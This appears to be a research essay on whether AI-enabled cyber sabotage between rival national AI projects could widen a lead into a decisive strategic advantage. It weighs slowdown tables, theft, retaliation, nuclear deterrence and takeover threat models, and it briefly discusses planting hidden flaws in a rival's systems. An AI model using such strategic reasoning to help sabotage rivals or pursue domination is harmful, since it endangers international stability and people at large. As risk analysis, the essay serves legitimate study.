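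In the strongest sense, a cyber lead would decide the race if it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses the term the same way. Delaney's definition is a little weaker, because the leader's competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched" but beating them might still be expensive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, in which the leader must be able to get what it wants through every kind of power and keep doing so indefinitely.

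A country's lead could be decisive in the sense that its rival never catches up, without giving it control over that rival. For example, if China never caught up with American AI but kept its nuclear weapons, it could still refuse to take orders from the United States.

### How long sabotage takes to widen a lead

If the attacker's own research continues at full speed, then

extra time lead = slowdown × duration.

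The table shows how long it would take to extend a six-month lead to 12 months. Delaney treats that added six months as the smallest delay that would matter. The lead ratios come from the 2025 poll and Dean's forecast.

| Slowdown | Lead ratio that goes with it | Time to widen a lead from 6 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 (Dean, April 2027) | 200 months |
| 10% | 4 (Dean, August 2027) | 60 months |
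| 33% | 23 (the poll) | 18 months |
| 40% | 50 (Dean, December 2027) | 15 months |

Even with a 40% slowdown, the attacker would need well over a year to decide the race. In the forecast, it doesn't have that long, because the slowdown reaches 40% only in December 2027 and defence starts to gain the advantage over attack in 2028.

Keeping an existing lead takes a smaller slowdown. Suppose a rival is six months behind but moves 20% faster than the leader, because copying is easier than inventing. The rival would catch up in 30 months. Slowing the rival by 17% would hold the gap at six months for as long as the leader could keep doing so. On Dean's figures, interpolated as before, that would take a lead ratio of about 7, which is still more than twice the ratio of 2 or 3 that the tests of openly available models suggest.

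### Why a month is worth more when progress is fast

The speed of progress matters more than the length of the lead in months. If hacking ability doubles every four months, one extra month of lead multiplies the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's by 1.19, a barely noticeable change. If ability doubles every month, the same extra month multiplies the ratio by 2, and if it doubles every week, by about 20. In a comment on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, a reader uses this point to defend the idea that states would sabotage each other. The threat to a country comes from the gap in capability, and a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development.

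Kokotajlo made a similar argument from history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in that period. On that assumption, he put the chance that a single project could take over the world at 30% or more.

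His example of a six-month lead is too generous. He equates it with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed it comes to 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. By the same conversion, a month gained by sabotage equals between ten months and about eight years of industrial progress. A month alone wouldn't be enough, but it might take a country that was already 25 years ahead, in these terms, past the 30-year mark.

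Kokotajlo also argued that a leader that kept its discoveries secret would pull further ahead without attacking anyone. He later withdrew this part of the argument because he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has. A rival that finds 100 new ideas a year would need a year to catch up, but one that finds 1,000 a year would need about five weeks. Faster progress therefore shortens a lead in time unless the leader's stock of secrets grows just as fast. A shrinking lead gives the leader a reason to try sabotage, but some of the months it gained would only replace months it was losing anyway.

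A high ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's lasts only as long as both sides keep improving. If ability doubles every week, a one-month lead gives a ratio of 20. If AI then reaches some limit, the rival reaches the same limit a month later and the ratio drops to 1. The leader would have had that month to do something irreversible.

### Can sabotage feed on itself?

In principle, sabotage could create a feedback loop in which a longer time lead gives the attacker a higher lead ratio, a higher ratio lets it do more damage, and more damage lengthens its lead.

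The table converts time leads into ratios as before and interpolates the slowdowns from Dean's figures, so the slowdowns are only as reliable as his judgments. They also don't account for how hard each side is trying.

| Time lead | Doubling time of hacking ability | Lead ratio | Slowdown | Lead gained in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 | 3% | 0.1 months |
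| 6 months | 2 months | 8 | 18% | 0.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 64 | 43% | 1.3 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 | 10% | 0.3 months |
| 2 months | 2 weeks | 20 | 29% | 0.9 months |

The first row is close to the situation in early 2026, and the loop has little effect there. After a year of sabotage, the six-month lead has grown to about 6.4 months and the ratio has risen from 2.4 to 2.6. The loop accounts for a day or two of the added lead, and a constant 3% slowdown would have produced the rest.

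With a one-month doubling time, the loop has a large effect. At a constant slowdown of 43%, the lead would take 14 months to double, but if the slowdown rises with the lead, it would take about nine. By then the lead ratio is over 4,000 and the slowdown is above 90%, far beyond anything Dean or the specialists considered, so the last few months of that calculation are very unreliable.

In the fourth row, the doubling time is as short as in the third, but the attacker starts only two months ahead and barely benefits. Fast progress makes a long lead devastating but helps much less when the lead is short. If the lead is two months, ability has to double every couple of weeks before the rival loses close to one month in three to sabotage, as the poll described. That is roughly what Dean forecasts for late 2027.

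### The case that a hacking lead could decide the race

Put together, the case rests on five premises:

1. The attacker's hacking lead becomes large enough while the rival's project is still vulnerable.
2. The rival can't close the gap by stealing the attacker's models.
3. The attacker dares to use its lead, and the rival doesn't hit back in a way that cancels the gain.
4. The attacker can tell roughly how well the sabotage has worked.
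5. The resulting lead in AI gives it power that even a nuclear-armed rival can't resist.

Showing that sabotage could keep a leader in front requires only the first three. The fourth matters if the leader intends to rely on its lead, for example by slowing down to make its AI safer. The fifth is needed only for a decisive strategic advantage.

An argument with five premises, like this one, is easy to overrate. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, all five would have a 33% chance of being true together. At 60% each, the chance would be 8%.

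### The rival may harden too soon

Dean forecasts that DeepCent will be secure before OpenBrain's hacking becomes dangerous. He rates DeepCent's protection of its model weights on the RAND scale, and the rating rises most while the American lead in hacking is still small.

| Date | DeepCent's security level | OpenBrain's hacking lead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| December 2026 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
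| April 2027 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| August 2027 | 4.6 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 50 |

China starts preparing in mid-2026, before suffering any serious attack, because it fears that American hackers could cause it to lose the race. The attacker can't easily prevent this, because the danger becomes more obvious to its rival as the attacker's AI gets better at hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AIs to fix its own security flaws, and might then withstand even a top-priority attack by a state.

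Dean thinks a big enough lead in cyberattack would beat even very good security. He thinks that by mid-2027 only extreme isolation and secrecy between teams would keep American attacks from overwhelming the Chinese project, and that the project would still lose 40% of its speed by December. He is judging what AI could do to a target that no human team could reliably break into, and there is nothing to test that judgment against.

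A more practical reply is that the attacker could get in early and wait. At a security level of 1.2, DeepCent couldn't keep out a competent criminal gang, let alone an intelligence agency. A hidden flaw planted then might survive the move to an isolated site, but DeepCent would replace much of its code over the next two years. And if early access made the attack succeed, the attacker would have relied on good timing and human spies and wouldn't have needed a lead in AI hacking.

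### The rival may steal its way back

A single theft can take months off a lead, more than the weeks that sabotage adds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country able to steal its rival's models need never fall far behind if it has the skill to run and improve them. They add that it may not have to break in, since it can train its own model on the answers that the rival's model gives to paying customers.

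In Dean's forecast, the theft of early 2027 leaves OpenBrain about two months ahead in hacking instead of six. Regaining those four months would take 40 months of sabotage at a slowdown of 10%, or ten months at 40%. The theft also weakens the sabotage. If hacking ability doubles every month, cutting the lead from six months to two reduces OpenBrain's advantage from 64-fold to 4-fold, and the slowdown from 43% to 10%.

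Research ideas are harder to protect than models. A model's weights take up terabytes, but a month's most important insights might fit into a few pages. Dean estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American company have broad access to such insights and could probably write them down from memory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

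Stolen knowledge still takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but, as Kokotajlo points out, still needed another four years to build its own bomb. For AI, the main obstacle would be a shortage of computing power. Delaney notes that China might be unable to keep up with the United States even if it had the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. A thief with half the computing power would match the leader on the day of the theft and then start to fall behind again, though it could catch up by stealing the next model.

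### Retaliation and escalation

A country that believes it is being sabotaged can retaliate as well as repair its computers. It can sabotage the attacker in return, and a leader in the AI race with data centres spread across a continent has plenty of targets. It can also retaliate by means other than hacking. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before attacking American AI, and the United States would have to assume that China might think the same way.

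A cyberattack might not provoke a war, since states hack each other all the time without going to war over it. Delaney regards cyberattacks as already normal in a way that missile strikes on data centres are not. The victim may also be unsure who was responsible, since advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. In a race between two countries, though, the victim could guess without much proof.

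Small-scale sabotage probably wouldn't start a war, but a campaign that was about to decide the race might, because the victim would have far more to lose by tolerating it. Rendall and colleagues, in their survey, think a state might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. Patell and Guest observe that experts differ widely on how likely such a preventive war is. An attacker can therefore either settle for slowing its rival by a few per cent, and stay below the level that provokes a violent response, or try to slow it by a third and accept a real risk of war.

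A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how this trade-off works. It gives the smallest prize, V*, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy before it can hit back, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 0 and D is 100, the prize must be at least 100 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of disarming the enemy. With a 10% chance, the prize must be at least 900.

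The same paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent of retaliation. A country that holds back doesn't make a global catastrophe any less likely, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back. This argument is about the decision to deploy dangerous AI. Sabotaging a nuclear power is much more like launching a first strike, with π now being the chance that the attack goes unpunished. If that chance is 90%, a prize of about 11 is enough, which may be why states hack each other so freely. At 50%, the prize must again be 100, and one extra month of lead might not be worth that much to anyone.

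The attacker could try to calm the victim by promising not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest find such promises hard to make believable, because an aggressive country would have every reason to make the same promise and then break it once it was strong enough. A country caught ruining its rival's research would be even harder to believe.

### The attacker may not know whether it worked

The damage from successful sabotage of research is harder to see than the damage from a missile strike, which a satellite can photograph. The sabotaged company still looks busy but makes less progress than it should, and, as with Stuxnet, outsiders can't easily tell how fast the work would otherwise have gone.

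Even the rival's progress is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The poll's extra month is smaller than the three-month spread in AISI's estimate of four to seven months for openly available Chinese models, and a secret project would be harder to assess than a public model.

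An attacker with a foothold in the rival's network might be able to read the rival's results as well as spoil them. But the better isolated the target is, the less likely the attacker is to be able to do both. A flaw carried by hand into an air-gapped site may spoil results without sending anything back to the attacker.

Sabotage delays the rival whether or not anyone measures the delay, but a lead of unknown size is dangerous to rely on. If the leader believes it has gained three months and spends them on safety checks, but the rival found the fault after a week, the rival may overtake it. If the leader wrongly thinks the sabotage failed, it may resort to missiles unnecessarily. Poor visibility also weakens the idea that mutual sabotage could keep the peace. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that arrangement to be stable only if countries can see a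 great deal of each other's projects and can disrupt them.

### Nuclear deterrence may survive

Even if sabotage gives the leader much better AI than anyone else, the leader still has to turn that advantage into power over a country with nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher list this as a separate challenge for any national project that hopes to win the race.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment make the strongest form of the objection in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argue that no lead in AI will bring total dominance unless AI can destroy a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Delaney explains why destroying that ability is so hard. A country can keep the computers that control its missiles off every network, and a cleverer scheme, such as blocking the launchers with swarms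 of tiny drones, would probably miss some of them. If an attack disabled 95% of an arsenal of 400 warheads, the remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities.

Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could change this. Deterrence has always depended on weapons that can survive a first strike, and military planners have long studied how to destroy those weapons. AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues also mention the view that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat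 them.

The leader also needs time to design new weapons, build them in large numbers and put them in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly for factories to produce them very quickly. A leader two months ahead has little time to build anything before its rival knows how to build the same thing. Sabotage that added a month to the lead would help, but sabotage is most effective in a very fast race, where a given lead ratio leaves the fewest months for construction.

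Even trying to win the race through cyberattack could be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) expects that the less confident nuclear states are in their ability to strike back, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. If the leading state's hackers wrecked a rival's AI project, the rival would have good reason to lose that confidence, even if the hackers had not tried to access its missile systems.
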